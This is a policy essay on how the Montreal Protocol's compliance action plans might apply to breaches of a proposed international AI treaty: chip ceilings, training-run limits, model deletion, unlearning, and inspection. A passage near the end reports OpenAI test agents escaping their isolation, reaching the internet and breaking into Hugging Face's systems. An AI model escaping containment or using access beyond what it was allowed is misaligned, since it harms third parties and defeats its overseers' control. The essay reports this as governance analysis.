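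The draft also presumes bad intent. Unauthorized development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ozone procedure assumes nearly the opposite, since it provides for self-reporting.

If one country suspected another, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Under the Montreal Protocol it would have three months. If the explanation did not settle the matter, it would go to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspicious site. *A Tentative Draft* avoids this problem with a council of 15 that decides by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security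 Council would have seats but no veto, which might make them less willing to join.

After finding a violation, the Council could take actions that "may include" the following:

- requiring more monitoring or restrictions on AI activities
- requiring the country to give up AI hardware
- calling for sanctions
- recommending "Protective Actions"

Like the Montreal list, this one gives examples and leaves the choice open, but it has no equivalent of item A, assistance. The Council could use its power to require "additional monitoring or restrictions" to impose a dated plan, but neither draft mentions such a plan. *A Tentative Draft* also does not explain what should happen to a model that a developer has already trained above the limit.

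Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. A country could take them on "credible evidence" without waiting for the Council, which would review them afterwards. They are meant as a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. The country acting would have to state publicly what would make it stop, such as the verified surrender of the chips, but the draft does not guarantee the accused any time to comply.

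To explain the dispute rules, Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention's articles on clarification, dispute settlement and sanctions. They do not mention the Convention's 2012 destruction plans, which set dates. Their precedents for Protective Actions include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes of June 2025.

### The case for a fast response

Scher and colleagues argue for acting quickly mainly because "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Once such a system exists, they argue, governments must control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones, which requires much more intrusive supervision. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. They therefore set the compute limit low and treat any excess as potentially dangerous.

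Large clusters can also reach the limit quickly. By their calculation, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours, 10,000 in about 28 hours, 1,000 in 12 days, and 16 in two years. These times assume that the chips run at full rated speed, which real training runs do not achieve.

On the same assumption, a cluster of 100,000 could perform about 43 times the permitted number of operations in the five days allowed for an explanation, so even this draft's deadlines are too slow to stop a large run that has already begun. The draft's main protection is that American and Chinese inspectors would be at the training facility and would have to give written approval before any run above 10²² FLOP started. The complaint procedure matters more for hidden clusters, which would probably be smaller and slower.

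The short deadlines are also meant to restrain the accusers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country ten days to respond to a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues halved this, hoping that a ruling would come "fast enough for parties to wait" before they took Protective Actions. They think a slow procedure would make an attack more likely, because a worried government would not wait for it to finish.

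### Time to join, but not to recover

The same draft does give countries time to meet its limits at the start. Within 120 days of its entry into force, each country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a monitored facility and submit a register. An appendix breaks the work into steps:

| Time after entry into force | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
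| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | All above 16 |

These dates apply to every member before anyone has broken a rule, so they correspond to the Montreal Protocol's own schedule of limits rather than to the benchmarks in an ozone plan. A country that missed a date would have no extra time to catch up.

The paper's schedule suggests that some countries would need a compliance action plan. The search for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips is expected to take up to two years, but the treaty text requires countries to consolidate them within 120 days. On that timetable, many members would be in breach from day 121. Such a breach would be much like Albania's, because the government would lack the means to comply on time. The draft has the same provisions for this kind of breach as for a secret training run.

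A country could also fall out of compliance because the rules changed. The head of the technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last 30 days unless the Council extended it. The draft has no rule for a run that was legal when it started but exceeds the new limit.

The longest period is the 12 months' notice a country would have to give before leaving. During that time, it would hand over or disable its large clusters under supervision. Another appendix describes six stages of negotiation, beginning with declarations and hotlines and reaching binding limits in the fourth. It gives no dates for the stages and calls them hypothetical.

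### Proposals from 2026

Newer work has focused on how to detect a breach and how to end the limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an agreement into three parts: the rules, the institutions that penalize violations, and the technology that detects and prevents them. It examines only the technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that most international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips.

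Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when members should relax a compute limit. He finds that existing proposals expect violations to lead to sanctions or go to the Security Council, or else imagine that members could shut down each other's chips remotely. He assumes members could not do this, so a great power's main reason to comply would be its reputation. He recommends keeping the limit for a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for raising it. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

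This approach would deal with some pressure to break the limit by raising the limit for everyone or letting a country leave, not by giving one country a compliance plan. Finke's survey of earlier treaties includes the Montreal Protocol, but it covers how treaties end, not how they handle a breach.

Wagman (autumn 2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for a pact with shared warning signs and "enforceable brakes". Martin and Kelly (autumn 2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

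Some proposals include milder forms of pressure. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Losing a certificate would resemble the suspension of trading rights under item C. They also favour sharing AI's benefits with countries that join a treaty, which could work somewhat like the Multilateral Fund if members made the benefits depend on compliance. But they present both ideas as reasons to sign a treaty and do not develop either into a response to a breach.

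### Commitments under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also has a compute threshold, but it applies to companies rather than countries, and its rules for exceeding the threshold are much closer to a negotiated plan. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the model's risks. The threshold triggers these duties but does not cap compute, so the company may still train and sell the model.

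The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Article 93 lets it ask a company to comply, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

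This resembles how a country and the Implementation Committee agree on a plan. The company proposes measures, and the Commission takes no further action as long as it is satisfied. The Act does not require the commitments to include dates, but the Commission could insist on them. The Commission also has more power than the Committee, since it can order a recall or fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can close a case by accepting commitments without finding a breach, whereas the ozone parties usually record one.

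Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Like the 120 days in the treaty draft, this is time to adjust to new rules.

### When a model is ahead of its safeguards

Several AI developers have published their own capability thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. One threshold in later versions was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

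Under the May 2025 version, if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same protection but were quicker to introduce, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model and use a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would delete them.

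This text dealt more directly than the others with a capability that already exists. It set no fixed deadline for finishing the permanent safeguards but required the company to reduce the risk in the meantime, whereas an ozone plan lets the excess itself continue for a while.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly distinguished between a model having a capability and being released. A model with "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needed them during development too. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

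A company can rewrite such a framework much more easily than a country can amend a treaty. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped the firm promise to hold a model back until its safeguards were ready.

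## Would a plan suit an exceeded AI limit

A compliance action plan would suit a country that holds too many AI chips or registers them late, as long as the chips stay switched off in the meantime. It would be a poor fit for a finished model, because people can copy a model faster than a committee can read a plan. No treaty has tested either claim. Both rest on comparisons with the ozone, climate and weapons cases, and on what inspectors can currently check.

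Ozone plans were tolerable because countries could remove their excess, trade records gave some check on their figures, a few more years of excess did limited harm, and many breaches were innocent. The table applies these four conditions to five ways of exceeding an AI limit.

| Breach | Can the country remove the excess? | Can outsiders check? | Possible harm in the first 90 days | Could it be innocent? |
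|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many chips | Yes | Yes, at known sites | Large if the chips run, small if they are off | Yes |
| Late register or monitoring equipment | Yes | Mostly | Depends on what the unmonitored chips do | Often |
| Training run that passes the limit | Yes, if it stops at once | The stop, yes; saved copies, no | The developer finishes the model | Yes, if the excess is small |
| Finished model above the limit | Only by deleting every copy | No | Copying, theft or use | Sometimes |
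| Model above a capability limit | The country can withdraw it, but may not be able to remove the ability | Withdrawal, mostly; removal, no | Misuse, or an accident in testing | Often |

### Too many chips

A cap on the number of AI chips a country may hold is the AI limit most like an ozone limit. Inspectors can count the excess chips, and the country can sell them abroad, destroy them or unplug them.

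A country could also exceed such a ceiling innocently. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, of which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. A government might declare its holdings in good faith and find a warehouse of undeclared chips a year later. Replacing old chips could also put a country over the ceiling. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. If a treaty with a national ceiling copied that rule, a country could go over because the certificates were late.

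Inspectors can check a shutdown with simple tools. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, inspectors can use power draw and perhaps thermal images to confirm that an operator has unplugged a whole data center, as long as they know about any backup generators. If the operator unplugs only some of the servers, inspectors need cameras or visits. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis see no technological obstacle to regular inspections or continuous monitoring of data centers.

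It is much harder to tell what running chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use alone. Inspectors don't have to work out what the chips are doing if the power is off.

All of this works only at sites the inspectors know about. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined country might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The country could then meet every benchmark for its declared chips while training a model elsewhere, much as Russia may have kept a nerve agent that its destruction plan did not cover.

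### An illustration with 200,000 chips

Suppose a country holds 200,000 chips above its ceiling. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100, and runs at 40 percent of that speed on average. This case is invented, but the speeds are realistic. Together the excess chips perform

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so they perform about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

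| Total computation | Time the excess chips need |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 35 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 2 weeks |
| 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 145 days |

*How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The excess chips could pass the loosest limit in five months. In three months, the time a country has to answer a first letter under the Montreal Protocol, they could perform more than 600 times the computation that the strictest proposal allows for a single model.

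An ozone-style schedule would make little difference. Suppose the country got rid of 50,000 chips at the end of each quarter and kept the others running. It would meet every benchmark and be back under its ceiling within a year, but the excess chips would have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

Partial cuts help much less with AI chips than with refrigerants, where halving a country's excess consumption roughly halves the extra damage. A country that halves its excess chips only doubles the time it needs to train a forbidden model, from three and a half hours to seven at the strictest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. If it kept just 1 percent of them running, those 2,000 chips would still pass that limit in about two weeks.

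The country therefore has to switch the chips off, with inspectors watching, before any plan for disposing of them begins. Once the chips are off, their running total stops rising, and it matters much less whether disposal takes three months or a year. Some risk remains because the country could turn the chips back on and exceed the strictest limit the same afternoon. Inspectors could reduce that risk by removing the cables that link the chips and storing the cables elsewhere.

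A shutdown might also interrupt useful services. In the first version of their report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss a less drastic measure, limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions with an existing model but could not efficiently join a large training run. At the speeds assumed here, one group working alone would need over seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Limiting data transfer instead of shutting chips down would be a reasonable exception for a hospital system, for example, but a risky rule for all 200,000 chips, because developers are getting better at training across slow links.

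### Late registers and missing meters

A country might stay within its chip limit but fail to register its chips on time or install the required monitoring equipment. Such a breach resembles the faulty accounts that Kyoto's enforcement branch dealt with, which the countries mostly corrected within a year.

A country's failure to register its chips on time would often be innocent. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a country to register the location, type and quantity of its chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and to update the register at least every 90 days. A government with many universities and small cloud companies could easily miss the first deadline.

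Monitoring equipment might take much longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. If a treaty required them by a fixed date, many members might miss it because nobody could sell them the equipment, and punishing those members would not speed up production.

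A plan could set benchmarks for this kind of work, such as half the chips registered by day 30 and all of them by day 90. It would also have to cover chips that nobody monitors yet. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspection can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras right away, if the country let them in. Where no check gives enough assurance, the draft by Scher and colleagues already requires the operator to switch the hardware off.

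The main danger is that a country uses the extra time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues raise this objection to staged deadlines in general. A plan could require a rough count within days and serial numbers later, so that chips could not quietly disappear in between. Inspectors could also compare buildings with their design documents, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests this as a way to rule out hidden rooms full of chips.

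### A training run that passes the limit

A developer can stop a training run in minutes, and few people depend on a model that is still in training, so a schedule for winding down the run would serve no purpose. Albania, by contrast, could not stop refilling its refrigerators with refrigerant overnight without doing damage.

Small excesses could be innocent. Developers have to estimate a run's total computation in advance, and they may repeat part of it after a hardware failure. They could also misapply the counting rules. Scher and colleagues count either all the operations or their equivalent in a standard number format, whichever is higher, and they include large searches for good training settings if these change the model. An honest engineer could easily be off by 8 percent, the size of Tajikistan's HFC excess.

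The country might even be able to remove this excess. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If a run stopped at 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the last checkpoint below the limit was at 0.99 × 10²⁴, the developer could keep that copy and delete all later ones. Inspectors could confirm this only if they had followed the checkpoints from the start. Otherwise they would have to take the developer's word, as regulators now do for the amount of computation used. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check the training totals that developers report.

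A plan could still help prevent a repeat after the run has stopped. It could set dates for installing an automatic stop at, say, 90 percent of the limit and for having outsiders check the developer's counting method. Liechtenstein's Kyoto plan did much the same for its registry.

### A finished model

Once a country has finished training a model that exceeds the limit, it cannot undo the computation, and what remains is the model file. It can get back under the limit only by deleting every copy of that file. It can delete the copies it knows about in an afternoon, but it cannot easily prove that no others exist.

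American regulators have already ordered a company to delete models by a fixed date. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo app company Everalbum of misusing its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed with those customers' biometric data. The company had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so, report again after a year, and produce records within ten days of a request. The order lasts at least 20 years. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company confirmed in January 2022 that it had deleted the models. Mintz counted three later settlements of the same kind.

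Like a compliance action plan, the order has dates, reports and follow-up checks. But the public evidence of deletion is the company's own statement, which carries weight because lying to the FTC is a crime. A treaty body could not prosecute a government for perjury. The 90 days would also be far too long for a dangerous model.

Better technology would only partly solve this problem. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a device has altered a model as agreed, so that it stops relying on certain data. The method doesn't cover physical deletion, because an archived copy of the old version may survive on the device. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) similarly notes that an operator can remove training data from one store while it remains in backups or checkpoints. Both papers are about removing data rather than destroying whole models, but the same difficulty applies, because a check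 on one computer reveals little about what is on another.

Good security from the start would help more. If a model had never left a monitored building, inspectors could watch the operator destroy the storage drives and be fairly confident that the model was gone. Barnett and colleagues judge that the security of model weights needs significant effort before governments could rely on it. They also warn that control could become impossible once weights spread widely.

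A country can commit this kind of breach innocently, for example if its government lowers the limit after a developer has finished training a model, or if a company hid a training run from the government. Even then, the country should cut off all access the same day, seal the storage, and delete the model under inspection soon afterwards. Any later dates in the plan could cover only follow-up visits, because someone could copy the model for as long as it stays available.

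After deletion, the developer's engineers would also still remember which methods worked, much as Iran's engineers still knew how to run advanced centrifuges. They might already have used the large model's answers to train a smaller one, which could be under the limit.

### A model that tests as too capable

Exceeding a capability limit is probably the easiest breach to commit by accident, because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. A developer could stay within every compute limit and still discover in testing that its new model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the treaty punished developers for such discoveries, they would have a reason to test less.

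The developer can withdraw the model immediately, but removing the ability is much harder. One approach is "unlearning", in which engineers retrain a model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes an experiment on a model that had supposedly lost hazardous knowledge. Further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities. The researchers concluded that current methods mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

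Researchers have made some progress since. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a method meant to survive this kind of retraining, but its experiments cover only that kind of attack, and the paper warns against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) presents a method that can prove a model has forgotten particular training data, but the full proof works only for a simple kind of model, which scored below 50 percent on a standard image recognition test. For models trained in the usual way, the paper concludes that no one can tell from the outputs whether the data are gone.

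Test scores make poor benchmarks. A plan could require that a model fail a test of weapons knowledge by 1 June, and the developer could meet that date by training the model not to give the answers, even though the information remains in it. Anyone with a copy of the model might then undo that training with little effort.

Keeping a model unreleased does not make it safe either. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A plan for a dangerous model would therefore have to restrict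 internal testing from the first day, as well as release.

Dates are more useful for deciding when a withdrawn model may return. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It disputed the reasons for the order but trained a new filter that blocked that method, and access returned in stages until 1 July. This was an American export order, and nobody had broken a treaty, but withdrawing the models first and restoring access after a fix was a sensible sequence. Perez examined forty AI laws and policies and found that seven had binding requirements to stop a system, but none fully explained when it could resume. A compliance action plan could set out the conditions for resuming.

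### Kyoto's deduction needs a running total

Kyoto's rules deducted 1.3 times a country's excess emissions from its next allowance. A similar deduction could work for AI only if the treaty gave each country a total computation budget.

Suppose a country may use 10²⁷ FLOP a year for all its AI training and uses 1.1 × 10²⁷. The excess is 10²⁶. At Kyoto's penalty rate of 1.3 times the excess, the deduction is 1.3 × 10²⁶, and next year's budget falls to 8.7 × 10²⁶. This calculation works because the treaty limits the country's total training, as Kyoto limited total emissions. Such a treaty would also require reliable meters on nearly every AI chip for the whole year.

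Most AI proposals instead limit single training runs, so a country may carry out a thousand runs just below the limit without breaking it. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer uses 1.2 × 10²⁴, Kyoto's deduction of 1.3 times the excess would be 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but there is no yearly allowance to take it from. The treaty could lower the limit for the developer's next run to 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but the developer could start another run of that size straight afterwards, and it would still have the model from the run that broke the limit.

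Even with a yearly budget, repayment would not undo the breach. A country can roughly make up for a tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted by avoiding another tonne later, but giving up computing operations next year would not weaken a model it trained this year.

### The case for plans

An AI treaty would depend heavily on countries admitting when they have exceeded its limits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on declared chips cannot rule out research in small secret data centers. If inspectors can't find every breach, it helps if officials who discover one have a reason to report it.

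The most detailed treaty draft gives countries that exceed a limit a reason to keep quiet, because it presumes bad intent and allows military strikes in response. An official who found a forgotten cluster of chips might prefer to scrap it secretly. If an action plan were available, the official could report the cluster and expect a few months of inspections.

The ozone record offers modest support for this. Israel and Russia reported themselves, though the Secretariat would soon have seen their excesses in the yearly data. North Korea kept reporting figures that put it in breach, even though it got no help in return. Governments may report honestly for reasons that have little to do with plans, but the threat of an air strike would give them a new reason to hide a breach.

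Plans also help keep countries inside a treaty, where inspectors can monitor them. Inspectors could keep watching the American chemical weapons stockpile through eleven years of delay, whereas Canada left the Kyoto Protocol. If the United States or China exceeded an AI limit, nobody could easily force it to comply, and a negotiated schedule might be the only alternative to the treaty's collapse.

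A good first benchmark would also help show whether a government is unable or unwilling to comply, a distinction the ozone committee found hard to make. Switching off a chip requires no foreign aid or new equipment, so a government that controls the building and still refuses to do it within a day is probably unwilling.

### The case against

The main objection to a plan is that it would give a country time to benefit from the breach. A country gains most from excess chips in the first weeks, when it can train a model that others have agreed not to build. It could then surrender the chips on schedule, meeting every benchmark, and keep the model.

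Courts and regulators face a version of this problem with data that companies obtained illegally. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright and AI training, argues that if a company only has to delete the source files after its model has shipped, the law in effect subsidizes the shortcut. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra similarly called the order for Everalbum to delete its models an "important course correction", because Google and Facebook had paid fines of $170 million and $5 billion in earlier cases without having to give up the algorithms they had developed.

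Delay would also make the same excess of chips more dangerous, whereas an excess of refrigerant does not become more potent over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued through a two-year plan, chips still over the limit at the end could do what would have taken nine times as many at the start.

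If someone steals a dangerous model in the second week of a plan, revising the schedule can't undo the theft, because the thief has a copy of the weights. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the parties can give a country a new date when it misses an ozone benchmark, as they did with Honduras.

These objections are convincing against any plan that lets the excess continue, as nearly all the ozone plans did. They are much weaker against a plan that starts after the chips are switched off, because the country then gains little from further delay. They still hold for a finished model, because nobody can confirm that every copy is out of use.

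The country might already have trained a forbidden model before anyone noticed the excess chips, so the two breaches should be treated separately. The country could have a plan for its chips, but it would also have to explain what they had been running, and seal and delete any forbidden model at once. This approach depends on honest records, and a country that trained the model deliberately has a strong reason to falsify them.

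### A sample plan for the extra chips

The plan below is for the invented country with 200,000 chips above its ceiling. Day 0 is the day the country reports the excess or the treaty body finds it.

| Deadline | What the country does | How inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Cuts power to all the excess chips and admits inspectors | Power readings, thermal images and visits |
| Day 3 | Lists the sites and serial numbers, and hands over records of what the chips have run | Comparison with electricity bills and sales records; rerunning a sample of the work |
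| Day 7 | Disconnects the chips from each other and stores the cables elsewhere | Seals, cameras and continuous power meters |
| Day 21 | Proposes how to sell or destroy the chips | The treaty body answers within two weeks |
| Day 90 | Holds at most 120,000 excess chips | Destruction certificates, or the buyer's own register |
| Day 180 | Holds at most 50,000 | The same |
| Day 270 | Holds none | A full count at every declared site |
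| Two more years | Accepts visits at short notice | Random counts and searches for hidden sites |

The first three deadlines deal with the danger, so they are short and leave nothing to negotiate. The later ones can allow more time, because chips without power can't be used for training. Buyers of the chips would have to be treaty members with room under their own ceilings, or the excess would only move to another country.

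The owners would have their own reasons to finish early. At 2025 prices, 200,000 H100s would cost about $6 billion, and AI chips are typically useful for only a few years. The owners would therefore lose money every month the chips stayed in storage, and would probably press their government to approve a sale.

The plan also needs consequences that start automatically, without another round of cautions. If a member country's excess chip draws power without permission, or inspectors cannot enter a site there for 24 hours, all other members stop supplying the country with AI chips and chipmaking equipment the next day. The country must also switch off one permitted chip for each excess chip it still holds. If it has merely missed a date for selling or destroying chips, only the supply ban applies. Both measures end when inspectors confirm that the country is back on schedule, or earlier if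 the other members vote to lift them. The UN sanctions on Iran returned in a similar way in 2025.

Cutting off supplies would hurt most countries far more than the suspension of HCFC trade could hurt North Korea. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that one company, ASML, makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and that three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. But a cutoff would be weakest against the countries that matter most, because China is building its own chip industry and the governments that host the key suppliers might refuse to cut off the United States.
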